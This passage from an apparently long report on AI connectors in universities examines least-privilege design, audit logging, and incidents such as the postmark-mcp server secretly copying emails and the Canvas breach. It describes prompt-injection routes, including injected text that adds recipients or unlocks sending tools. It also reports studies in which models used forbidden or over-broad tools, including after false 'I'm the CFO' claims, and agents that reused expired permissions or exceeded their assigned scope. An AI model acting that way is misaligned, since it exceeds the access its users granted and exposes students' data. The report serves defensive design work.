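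The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but this didn't remove it from computers where people had installed it. Postmark told users to delete it, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

An approval step would probably not have caught the copying. If the lecturer had used a server like this one for the reminder, the preview would have shown the 23 correct addresses and the right text. The server would have added the extra recipient after the lecturer clicked "approve", and the attacker would have received the names of 23 students who had missed a deadline.

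### The Canvas breach

The largest breach in this section involved no AI connector, but the attacker collected data through Canvas's APIs, which connectors also use, and had more privileges than any lecturer.

Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* traces the breach to a flaw in the handling of support tickets from Free-for-Teacher, a version of Canvas that anyone could use without belonging to an institution. Hill's *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response* reports the more detailed account that Instructure gave in a customer webinar.

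| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April | A Free-for-Teacher user submits a support ticket with a linked file that contains hidden code |
| 25 April | A support worker opens the ticket, and the code runs in the worker's signed-in session |
| 28 to 30 April | The attacker uses the worker's privileges to collect data through Canvas's APIs |
| 29 to 30 April | Instructure detects the activity and revokes the access |
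| 6 May | Instructure tells customers that Canvas is fully operational, with no ongoing unauthorised activity |
| 7 May | The attacker uses a second flaw, in the discussion feature, to put a ransom note on about 300 login pages; Instructure takes Canvas offline |
| 12 May | Instructure tells customers that it has reached an agreement with the attacker |

A stolen session works much like a stolen token. The support worker had already signed in, so Canvas treated the attacker's requests as the worker's own. Hill criticises Instructure for presenting the events of 7 May as a separate incident even though the company itself said the second flaw let the attacker "sidestep our earlier fix".

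Instructure has confirmed that the attacker took usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages between users. It found no sign that the attacker had obtained passwords, dates of birth, government identifiers or financial information.

The figure of 275 million people came from the attackers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported it on 7 May as part of the ransom demand, in which the group threatened to leak data on students and staff at nearly 9,000 institutions. The attackers had reason to exaggerate, and Instructure has not confirmed the number.

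The figure has since appeared in official records. Wisconsin DATCP's *Data Breaches*, a state agency's public list, gives the number affected as "Reportedly 275 million users". Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) then included Wisconsin's entry in its total of 343 million people for the first half of the year. The Canvas figure makes up almost 80% of that total, although the report is based on filings with US agencies and Canvas has users worldwide. Readers may mistake the figure for a count of the people affected, but nobody has published such a count.

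Reports from individual institutions are better evidence, and they vary widely:

- University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026) reports that the data included Canvas messages from 2019 to May 2026. The university has contacted a small number of students whose messages contained information that may put them at greater risk of identity theft.
- Portland State University's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that the attacker accessed messages between its users but not its list of names and email addresses.
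- San José State University learned from Instructure that the attacker had not taken its Canvas data, as Del Casino and Wessells (2026), in *Canvas Update, May 27, 2026*, told staff and students.
- Scroxton (2026), in *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*, puts the number of affected British universities at about 160.

The attackers may therefore have taken years of private messages from an institution on their list, or nothing. Many universities waited months to find out. In late July, Portland State knew that the attacker had accessed messages but did not know what the messages contained. Instructure expected to provide that information in late September.

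The messages were probably the most harmful part of the loss. Melbourne now reminds students not to send health or other confidential information through Canvas messages, and to use a separate portal for extension applications. A lecturer's connector with access to Canvas messages can read the same kind of material. It has access to far fewer people's data, but it can also open essays and grades, which are not on Instructure's list of stolen data.

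Under the agreement, the attacker returned the data, provided what Instructure called digital confirmation of its destruction, and promised not to extort Instructure's customers. Portland State told its users that it could not verify any of this. The people whose data was taken have to rely on the attacker's word, because a copied file does not show where else it has been sent.

Besides setting new limits on personal tokens, Instructure added more sign-in checks, required staff to sign in again before entering customers' accounts, and stopped code on a web page from generating OAuth tokens. It planned to bring back Free-for-Teacher without its administrative and support functions. Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026) reports that the US Department of Education asked Instructure for information about its compliance with FERPA.

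Instructure has not explained how one support worker's session could reach so many institutions. The security researcher Helme suggests, while labeling this an inference, that the session had access across all of Canvas's customers because a support worker may need to look into any customer's problem. This explanation fits the outcome. If it is correct, a single signed-in employee had access to private messages at thousands of universities.

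Two other education breaches came to light in autumn 2026. *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reported a theft involving ETS, which manages testing services for California's public schools. *Letter from Turnitin CEO Chris Caren to customers on 30 November 2026* (Caren, 2026) says that flaws in the company's plagiarism-checking applications led to unauthorised access. The accessed data may include names and email addresses, but Turnitin has no indication that the intruder accessed students' papers. Neither breach has a known link to an AI connector, so the count at the end leaves both out.

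### A policy that the software did not apply

In January 2026, customers found that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat was summarising emails that had sensitivity labels. Their organisations had set up data loss prevention policies that should have stopped Copilot from using those messages.

TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidentiality labels. Inboxes were not affected. Copilot already had access to the user's own mailbox, and the bug removed an exception that administrators thought they had made to that access, without giving Copilot any new permission.

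Microsoft told the BBC that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", according to DIGIT. This reasonably addresses the fear that colleagues could read each other's mail. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* reports that, according to Microsoft, the user had written the emails. But an organisation that blocks Copilot from using labelled emails wants to keep their text away from the AI system, and the block failed for the affected emails.

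Copilot may also have processed information from people other than the author. TechRadar suggests that it probably processed whole threads in the two folders, including the incoming messages they quoted. If a lecturer replied to a student about an illness and labelled the reply confidential, Copilot could have summarised the student's words quoted in the Sent Items copy.

The number of people affected is unknown. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reported in February that Microsoft had not said how many organisations the fault affected. The article also lists protected health information among the material Copilot processed. The National Health Service in England, which had posted a notice about the fault for its staff, told the BBC that patient information had not been exposed, according to a report carried by Ada Derana. Both accounts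 could be accurate if the health service meant that nobody else saw the information.

Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, but TechRepublic reported mid-month that the work was still incomplete. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* later reported Microsoft's statement that it had deployed the update worldwide. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about an invented project. After the fix, Copilot responded that it had found a message but could not disclose its contents.

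That test took a few minutes and needed no special tools. Because a correct setting in the control panel gave no protection in January, an administrator who relies on labels could run the same check with a harmless message and repeat it after updates.

### What narrower permissions would have changed

Narrower permissions would have prevented one of the six incidents, made three less severe and left two unchanged. This assessment considers only limits that would still have let people do their work, since a connector with no access can't leak anything.

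| Incident | Type | People or organisations affected | Effect of narrower permissions | Who could have set them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | Demonstration | None | Prevented | The account holder |
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | None known | Reduced | The customer, by limiting what each user could open |
| Asana | Software fault | About 1,000 customers potentially exposed | Reduced | The customer, by limiting what connected users could see |
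| `postmark-mcp` | Attack | Unknown | Unchanged | Nobody |
| Canvas | Attack | No confirmed total; the attackers claimed 275 million | Reduced | Instructure |
| Copilot and labelled emails | Software fault | Microsoft gave no figure | Unchanged | Nobody |

Six cases are too few to estimate how often such incidents happen, and each is known only because a company or researcher chose to make it public. If a small AI company lost a lecturer's Canvas token, the university might never find out.

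Tighter permissions would have reduced the harm from EchoLeak but not prevented the attack, because it arrived by email and Copilot had to read incoming email to be useful. Tighter sharing settings on files would have left less for an attacker to take, but the attacker could still have reached the user's own mailbox.

Narrower permissions could arguably have prevented the Canvas incident. The malicious ticket came from a free account, and if the support worker's session had been limited to that account, the attacker would have learned nothing about students at paying universities. But Instructure hasn't published the limits of that session, and the attacker found another way in a week later. A university could not have narrowed the session itself, because the session belonged to an Instructure employee.

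Of the two unchanged cases, `postmark-mcp` already had about the least access it could work with. A tool that sends email has to receive the message, so a dishonest developer can copy it. The lecturer's best protection would have been to check who published the server before installing it. In the Copilot case, no mail permission could exclude labelled messages, so administrators had to rely on a policy to exclude them, and that policy failed.

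## Designing a connector with the least access it needs

Neither Canvas nor the mail systems offer a permission as narrow as "remind the students who haven't handed in Essay 2". The university can still build one, because its MCP server can refuse requests that Canvas or Outlook would accept.

### Effective access

A connector's *effective access* is what it can do once every limit applies:

```text
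effective access =   the user's rights
                   ∩ the token's scopes
                   ∩ the institution's policy
                   ∩ the tools shown to the model
```

The symbol ∩ means that an operation must be in all four sets. Even if the lecturer has the right to change grades in HIST-210 and the token includes `grades:write`, the model can't change a grade unless the server offers a tool for it. OpenAI similarly says that the connected account's permissions, the configured source and the workspace's policies each limit access in ChatGPT's apps.

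Someone who steals the token faces only the first two limits and whatever part of the policy Canvas itself enforces. The formula also describes only one connector at a time, and a conversation with two connectors has the access of both.

A general-purpose tool can give a connector much more access than it appears to have. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can bring about, including through any credential or tool server within its reach. By that definition, a server whose only tool runs code has all the access granted by the credentials that the code can use.

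Even for a simple request, an assistant can have much more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an assistant that uses GitHub's MCP server with an older type of token. The assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in any repository open to the user. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools.

This gap is hard to close in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no fixed purpose, so nobody can write the right policy until the user states the task. An agent asked to comment on one issue on a code-hosting site should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else. If the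 user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes. By then the agent may have read text from outsiders, so letting it work out its own new permissions is risky.

Reminders are easier to plan for because lecturers send them every term. The university can work out once what the task needs and build a small set of tools for it.

### Which tools the model sees

A developer could give the assistant every Canvas tool and instruct it to use only some of them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested how well this works, using a registry of 507 tools from services such as Stripe and Slack and 200 tasks that tempted a model to use a tool outside its role. For example, one task asked an analytics agent to issue a refund. Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools.

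Uppala compared three arrangements. In the first, the model had all the tools and no guidance. In the second, it had all the tools, a list of the permitted ones, and an instruction to use no others. In the third, it had only the permitted tools, because a proxy between the model and the tools checked the agent's role and removed all others from the model's tool list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

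| Model | No guidance | Written list of permitted tools | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, in case the model invents a tool name or copies one from injected text.

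False claims of authority were especially effective. When a request began with something like "I'm the CFO", Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool in 96% of cases without guidance and in 22% with the written list. At a university, someone might falsely claim to be the dean.

These percentages probably overstate how often an assistant would misbehave in use, because the main test forced the model to call a tool. In another test, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy and allowed them to decline. With only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call for 99% of the requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Removing the forbidden tools raised Qwen's figure to 86% and Llama's to 29%, so Llama still called a permitted tool for 71% of the requests. With a Canvas connector, that might mean a pointless search, or an unwanted message if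 the sending tool was on the list.

The proxy sorts tools by subject, such as payments or messaging, so an agent allowed to use a messaging tool could presumably still message anyone. Uppala also lists attacks that the proxy doesn't stop: a stolen key for signing agents' identities, a malicious tool description in the registry, and a helper agent with broader permissions than the agent that started it.

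A model may also choose a broader tool than it needs from among those it is allowed to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which can complete the task. The narrow tools sometimes fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The paper counts a choice as over-privileged if, within five turns, the model uses a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

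Six of the eleven models chose a broad tool over a narrow one in more than 30% of scenarios. In the education scenarios, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 65.3% for Qwen3-8B. Models did this more often after narrow tools failed. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after one narrow tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. The measure is strict, since a person might also try something else after two errors. But Canvas limits how many requests a program can send, so temporary failures are likely there, and an agent whose submissions query fails might export the whole gradebook instead.

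Ordinary safety training didn't reliably stop models from choosing tools with more access than the task needed. One method cut a model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of such choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructing models to prefer narrow tools helped somewhat, but less after failures.

Yang and colleagues then trained models to prefer narrow tools. They first showed the models worked examples of comparing the tools' permissions and retrying after temporary errors, then used reinforcement learning to reward finishing with narrow tools and penalise turning to a broad one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. A university can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude, and even 27.0% is too high for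 a tool that can export a gradebook, so it's safer to leave that tool off the server.

### When a tool may run

The assistant needs a sending tool to send the reminder, but not while it is still working out who is late. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) propose *risk-aware causal gating*, which shows the model a risky tool only once the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised it. Each tool has a record of what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what must be confirmed first. The record for `send_email` requires a fact called `recipient_confirmed`, and the tool isn't in the model's list until a trusted step sets that fact.

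The first test of the method used a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction it had the tools to carry out, with 240 attacks under each arrangement. All the attacks succeeded when the agent could see every tool, a quarter succeeded when it could see only the next tool on the shortest route to its goal, and none succeeded with gating. The agent still completed all its legitimate tasks.

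Seven language models then produced the same drop, from 25% to zero. The results were identical because a quarter of the benchmark's attacked tasks had a risky shortcut and the test forced the models to select a tool where it could. The results therefore confirm that the gate works but don't show how well the models resist injected text.

Gating still leaves several risks. Once `send_email` becomes available, the model can still give it the wrong address or put private details in the message. A developer may also label a risky tool as safe. Iyer and Babu stress that the protection fails if an attacker can forge the confirmation. If text in an email could set `recipient_confirmed`, anyone who wrote to the lecturer could unlock the sending tool. For the reminder, the server should confirm recipients against the Canvas class list and never against anything in a message.

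### What the arguments may contain

A tool's inputs, or *arguments*, often determine more about the risk than its name does. Compare two ways to build the sending tool:

```text
send_email(to, subject, body)

send_essay_reminder(body)
```

With a `send_email` tool, the model supplies the addresses, so injected text could cause it to add an outsider's. A narrower tool, `send_essay_reminder`, has no address field. The server looks up who hasn't submitted the essay and fills in the recipients itself, so the model can't use the tool to email an outsider.

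The limits on the course and the assignment also have to be in the server's settings, where the model can't change them. If the model passes `HIST-210` as an argument, it could pass another course instead, and Canvas would accept the request because the lecturer teaches both. The lecturer could choose the course from a menu when starting the task, and the server would then reject any call about a different one.

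The model can still write anything in the body of the message. It could mention one student's illness in a reminder to all 23, and no check on recipients would catch that. A fixed template that leaves only the deadline to fill in would prevent this, but the lecturer would lose most of the benefit of having a model write the message.

### How much data comes back

A server can also do the counting and filtering itself and return only the answer. *MCP Server* is the designers' account of rebuilding a Brightspace connector along these lines. The original had nine tools, most of which sent raw rows to Claude. A table of 50,000 grades could exceed the protocol's limit on response size, and Claude had to work out an average by reading through the rows.

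In the new version, Claude writes a short program in R, a language for statistics, and the server runs it and returns the result. In one example, the server filters a table of 523,041 grade records to a single course and returns one row with the number of students and the mean and median grade. The tool that describes a dataset used to return five sample rows, which in a table of students would be five people's records. It now returns statistics for each column instead.

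The designers wanted smaller responses and better analysis, and the privacy benefit is a side effect. The server still prints any table of up to 50 rows in full, and the first 20 rows of a longer one. It would return the full list of 23 late students, or every record from a small seminar. Its 800-kilobyte limit cuts off only very large responses.

The tool that runs the code is the bigger weakness. It runs any R program with the lecturer's own Brightspace credentials, and it doesn't isolate the program in a separate, restricted process. A model writes the program, possibly after reading text from an attacker. The designers compare using the tool to opening an R console on one's own computer, but someone at a console normally chooses what to run.

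A fixed query is safer for a task that lecturers repeat. A tool called `list_missing_essays` could check all 180 submissions on the server and return only the late students. It couldn't answer new questions, such as whether those students had also missed the seminar, but lecturers don't need those answers to send the reminder.

Averages and counts can reveal personal data when a group is small. If only one student in a seminar has an extension, the average mark of students with extensions is that student's mark. The server could refuse to report on groups below a minimum size, such as ten.

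The server can replace names with codes in the rows it returns, as the open-source Canvas server can, although the codes may still count as personal data in law. If the same server sends the reminder, it can turn the codes back into addresses after the model has finished.

Redacting free text is much less reliable. A filter can find an email address or a student number, but it may miss "my father, who teaches in your department, had a stroke on Monday". If the task doesn't need the text of students' messages, the server shouldn't return any of it.

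### What passes to a sub-agent

An agent may hand part of its work to a *sub-agent*, a second model with its own instructions and tools. If the sub-agent gets all of the first agent's permissions, narrowing the first agent's task achieves little.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats each agent as one link in a chain that extends from the user, through the organisation that runs the system, to the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools. In a well-designed system, authority shrinks or stays the same at each link. The review also argues that the system should check authority at every tool call, because a broad approval at the start doesn't establish that a later action is part of the task.

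A sub-agent can make the reminder safer if some deadline extensions are recorded only in email. The main agent would have the list of late students and the sending tool but no access to the mailbox. The sub-agent would search the mailbox for messages from those students but could not send anything. If one of the messages contained injected instructions, the sub-agent could follow them but would have no tool for passing data to an outsider.

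The sub-agent's answer could still carry the attack to the main agent, so the server should accept only a date or "none" for each student. This would also keep students' reasons for needing extensions out of the main conversation. An attacker could still get the sub-agent to return a false date, so a student might miss a reminder or receive one by mistake, but that is much less serious than a mailbox leak.

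Checking each call separately doesn't limit how much data many permitted calls can collect together. A sub-agent allowed to look up one student at a time can still look up all 180. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting this accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems. A simple cap, such as 30 lookups per task, would help with the reminder, but someone would have to choose a number for every kind of task.

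### When access ends

A task may finish long before its access token expires. If a reminder takes five minutes and the token lasts an hour, the assistant could use the same permissions for something else during the remaining 55 minutes.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that ends a coding agent's access when its task ends. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request others that a written contract allows. Each grant covers one resource and one kind of operation, such as editing a particular file. When the agent's work on that file is done, PORTICO withdraws the grant and rejects any later attempt to use it. PORTICO relies on a signal from a trusted source, such as a passing test, to determine that the work is done, and ignores the agent's own claim that it has finished.

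In ten runs, agents tried to reuse a permission after it should have ended, and PORTICO blocked them every time. An otherwise identical system that never withdrew permissions allowed the reuse in all ten runs. This difference follows directly from the design, so the effect on task completion is more informative. On a set of coding tasks that needed extra permissions partway through, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. Agents limited to their starting permissions completed 21%.

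For the reminder, the closing signal could be the mail system's confirmation that it has accepted all 23 messages. Santos-Grueiro didn't test PORTICO with connectors to online services such as Canvas, and PORTICO doesn't erase anything the agent has already read.

*Elastic least privilege*, the proposal from Parkinson and colleagues, puts a price on holding access. An agent has a small baseline of permissions at no cost and can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds that its owner sets. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly, and when the budget runs out the agent goes back to its baseline. The agent can see the prices, so it has a reason to choose narrower permissions and return them early. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is:

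```text
cost = s × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions)
s    = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination, here Willison's "lethal trifecta" of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out. With one of the three present, φ is 1/3 and *s* is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and *s* is 3.

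If the lecturer's assistant borrows permission to read submissions, which are sensitive, it uses 1.5 units of the budget a minute. If it then borrows permission to read the mailbox, which contains untrusted text, the rate rises to 3 × (1 + 1), or 6 units a minute. If it also asks to send mail, the system refuses, whatever the budget. The system still refuses if the assistant gives up its mailbox access first, because the text it read is still in its context. Sub-agents count towards the same total, so the version of the reminder that reads email would need an exception from the lecturer or an approved way to pass on only the dates.

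Elastic least privilege is still a proposal. In a short simulation used to illustrate it, an agent under attack gained read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out. The ban on the forbidden combination stopped the agent from publishing their contents, but the budget only limited how long it could read them. The paper acknowledges that a leak can take seconds and that nobody knows whether agents would respond to the prices.

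Ending access is harder when an agent keeps working after the user has left. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Introduces Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026) describes agents that run on their own cloud computers and use connected apps between conversations. If a lecturer disconnects Canvas, the agent can't fetch new records through that connection, but it keeps what is already in its context. Users can't inspect or edit the agent's individual memories. In its own testing, OpenAI found that the agents exceeded the scope of their assignments more often as other tasks came in between.

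A lecturer who wants to stop such an agent may have to act in several places. According to OpenAI, changing an app's permission in ChatGPT doesn't disconnect the app or cancel the access the user granted at Google or Microsoft. Deleting one of the new agents removes its context but not the files and conversations it created. The safest approach for a nightly check on missing essays is to start a fresh agent each night, with no memory of the last run, and to set an end date, such as the last day of term.

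### What a person can catch

Asking the lecturer to confirm an action can catch mistakes that no permission would prevent, such as a wrong deadline in the message. Confirmation doesn't help when the preview is accurate but the server does something else afterwards, as `postmark-mcp` did.

Approval also works less well the more often people have to give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment.

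An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than a lecturer about to email real students, and a dangerous shell command may be harder to recognise than a wrong name on a class list. But the same decline over a session could occur with any connector that asks the user to approve every step.

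Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it's dangerous, but the difference suggests they read plans more closely. For the reminder, one confirmation page is better than 23 separate prompts. The page would show all the names, the reason each student is on the list and the full message.

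Automated checks are spreading to other products. In October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check doesn't get tired, but in a test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic's check missed 7% even after improvements. It also can't detect that a student received an extension in a corridor conversation.

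### A narrow design for the reminder

The university could combine these limits in one connector. This version assumes that lecturers record extensions in Canvas, so the assistant never needs to read email.

1. The lecturer selects HIST-210 and Essay 2 from a menu, which opens the task for one hour.
2. The model asks for the missing essays. The server checks all 180 submissions against each student's deadline and returns 23 codes.
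3. The model writes the reminder.
4. The server shows the lecturer the 23 real names and the message, on a page that the model can't alter.
5. The lecturer approves. The server sends the messages from a mailbox that the university keeps for reminders, and then closes the task.

The model reads no emails, essays or discussion posts during this task, so a student has little opportunity to give it instructions. The table compares this design with a personal Canvas token and full access to the lecturer's mailbox. The figures are illustrative and are based on a lecturer's account that can open eight current and past courses with 900 students in total.

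| | Full token and mailbox access | Narrow design | What enforces the narrow limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Everything the lecturer can do in Canvas; reading, changing and sending any mail | Two: list the missing essays and send the reminder | The server's list of tools |
| Student records the assistant can reach | 900, with essays, grades and comments | 23, each with only a code | The server, which filters before it replies |
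| Possible recipients | Anyone with an email address | The 23 late students | The server, which takes recipients from Canvas |
| Duration | 90 days | One hour, or until the reminder goes out | The server, which closes the task |
| Records exposed if someone steals the Canvas credential | 900, with the power to change grades | 900, read-only | Canvas, through the key's scopes |

The last row shows how much the limits depend on the server. Canvas can't limit a scope to one course, so the server's own credential still gives access to all eight. A separate Canvas account with access only to HIST-210 would reduce the number of exposed records to 180. A bug in the server could undo the other limits too, so the university needs to test that the server refuses requests for another course, another recipient and a second batch of messages.

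### What narrow access costs

Some refusals will be wrong. In the gating study, a badly chosen setting caused the system to plan risky shortcuts that it then blocked, and half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed. A lecturer whose requests are wrongly refused may give up and upload the gradebook to a chatbot. The server should explain each refusal and offer a way to request more access.

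A narrow design can also give a worse answer. Because the server doesn't read mail, it will list a student whose extension is recorded only in an email. The lecturer has to notice this on the confirmation page or enter the extension in Canvas beforehand. With two or three extensions that's a small chore, but with 40 it could take longer than writing the reminders by hand.

The software adds little delay. Uppala's proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds per request on a single machine, and gating increased the amount of text the models processed by about 17%. Waiting for a person's approval takes far longer. If a nightly agent needs approval at two in the morning, the reminder may not go out until the lecturer wakes up and approves it.

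Upkeep is probably the biggest drawback. Someone has to describe every tool, judge its risk and revise the description when Canvas changes. Iyer and Babu had two people label a registry of about 100 tools and used the higher risk level where the two disagreed. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts for PORTICO took to write. A university can't do this work for every request a lecturer might make, but it could for a few common ones, such as reminders, deadline changes and course notices. For anything unusual, the assistant could have read-only access to one course, and the lecturer would make any changes by hand.

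## Recording what an agent did and for whom

Even a connector with narrow permissions can send a deadline reminder to a student who had an extension, or enter the wrong mark. If the student complains, the university needs a record that connects the lecturer's request to what the connector did in Canvas. Ordinary logs usually contain only parts of that record, spread across several places.

### What one entry should contain

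A log entry should show who asked, which agent and connector acted, what access they used, whose records they touched, what the system returned or changed, and who approved it. This entry, with invented values, covers the moment when the university's server sends the 23 reminders:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-30T09:14:32Z",
  "task_id": "essay-reminder-0417",
  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736",
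  "requested_by": "lecturer@example.edu",
  "agent": "university-assistant",
  "connector": "canvas-mcp 2.4",
  "token_id": "tok-58c1",
  "scopes": ["submissions:read", "messages:send"],
  "tool": "send_essay_reminder",
  "target": "HIST-210 / Essay 2",
  "students": ["Student_a81f03c2", "Student_5be94d17", "..."],
  "outcome": "23 messages accepted",
  "message_hash": "sha256:9c1e...",
  "approved_by": "lecturer@example.edu",
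  "approved_at": "2026-11-30T09:14:05Z",
  "preview_hash": "sha256:9c1e..."
}
```

The `token_id` is a reference number. If the log held the token itself, anyone who could read the log could use the token. The log identifies students by codes, and the university keeps the matching names elsewhere.

Each hash is a short fingerprint that the server calculates from a text. The two hashes match, which indicates that the server sent the text it had shown the lecturer. If the university keeps a copy of the message, it can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has edited the copy.

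The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Surapani and colleagues would also record the outcome of each policy check, including refusals. A refused request for another course may be the first sign that the model is following injected text.

### Why ordinary logs fall short

No single system has all the information in the sample entry.

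| Question | System that normally has the answer |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and in what words? | The assistant's application |
| Which tool ran, and with what inputs? | The MCP server |
| Which token and scopes allowed it? | The authorization server |
| Whose record did it read or change? | Canvas |
| Who received the message? | The mail system |
| Who approved it? | Whichever program showed the confirmation page |

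Without a shared reference number, an investigator has to match these records by time and account name, which may not work if the lecturer was also using Canvas in a browser that minute. Relying on one system's log is also risky, because a malicious server like `postmark-mcp` could omit the hidden recipient from its own log. Only the mail system's log would then show the extra copy.

A personal token makes the problem worse because the agent acts under the lecturer's name. The University of Missouri System, in justifying a ban on personal tokens, says that Canvas logs don't reliably identify the system or service using a token. It says this makes it difficult to investigate incidents, report under FERPA, and respond to disputes with students or staff. A log may still contain clues, such as the network address of a request, but a student who asks which company's software opened their essay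 may learn only that the lecturer's account did.

The MCP server could fill this gap, but the NSA found that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. The protocol gives basic guidance but leaves each developer to set audit requirements and decide whether to link activity to an identity. MCP has a logging feature, but it sends a server's messages to the client and doesn't serve as an audit record. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, lists that feature as proposed for deprecation in favour of general-purpose logging tools.

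Sub-agents lengthen the chain of delegation. Surapani and colleagues use the term *attribution gap* for calls that have valid credentials but can't be traced to a task a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. They suggest that accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That overstates the finding, because an organisation that can trace actions in most but not all of its environments would also fall outside the 28%.

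### Tokens that name the user and the agent

A university can give an agent its own identity, so that logs show `university-assistant` instead of the lecturer. But hundreds of lecturers may use the same agent, and the logs would not show which of them it was acting for, so the token needs to identify both the agent and the lecturer.

OAuth token exchange, an IETF standard, provides a way to do this. A program swaps one token for another, and the new token can include an `act` claim, short for "actor". A claim is a statement inside a token. For the reminder, the main claims might be:

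```json
{
  "sub": "lecturer@example.edu",
  "act": { "sub": "university-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://canvas-mcp.example.edu",
  "scope": "submissions:read"
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the person whose rights the token carries, and `act` identifies the software using them. If the assistant passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent becomes the actor and the assistant moves into a second `act` inside the first. Under the standard, a server bases its access decision on that person and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors for information, so they are useful mainly in a log.

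The standard calls this *delegation*. In *impersonation*, the token names only the lecturer, so the receiving system can't detect that someone else is using it. Pasting a personal Canvas token into a connector has the same effect.

Microsoft uses its own claims for agents that have an identity in Entra:

| How the agent works | Identity in the `oid` claim | How the token marks the agent |
|---|---|---|
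| For a signed-in user | The user | `azp` or `appid` holds the agent's ID; `xms_act_fct` includes 11 |
| On its own | The agent | `xms_act_fct` and `xms_sub_fct` both include 11 |
| Through its own user account | The agent's account | `xms_act_fct` includes 11; `xms_sub_fct` includes 13 |

The first arrangement suits a lecturer who asks for a reminder and waits. A nightly agent would probably use one of the others, and its token would then not identify a person. The university would need a separate record of which lecturer set up the agent and when the agent's permission ends.

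These claims help an investigator only if the receiving system logs them. In a May 2026 FAQ, Microsoft said that Entra's audit logs showed agents as ordinary applications or users. By September, Microsoft had documented an `agentType` field that marks them. But the audit logs cover events such as creating an account, while requests to read mail through Microsoft Graph go into a separate activity log. In May, that log also listed agents as applications or users, so an administrator had to combine it with the sign-in log to find out which requests came from agents.

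### One identifier for the whole task

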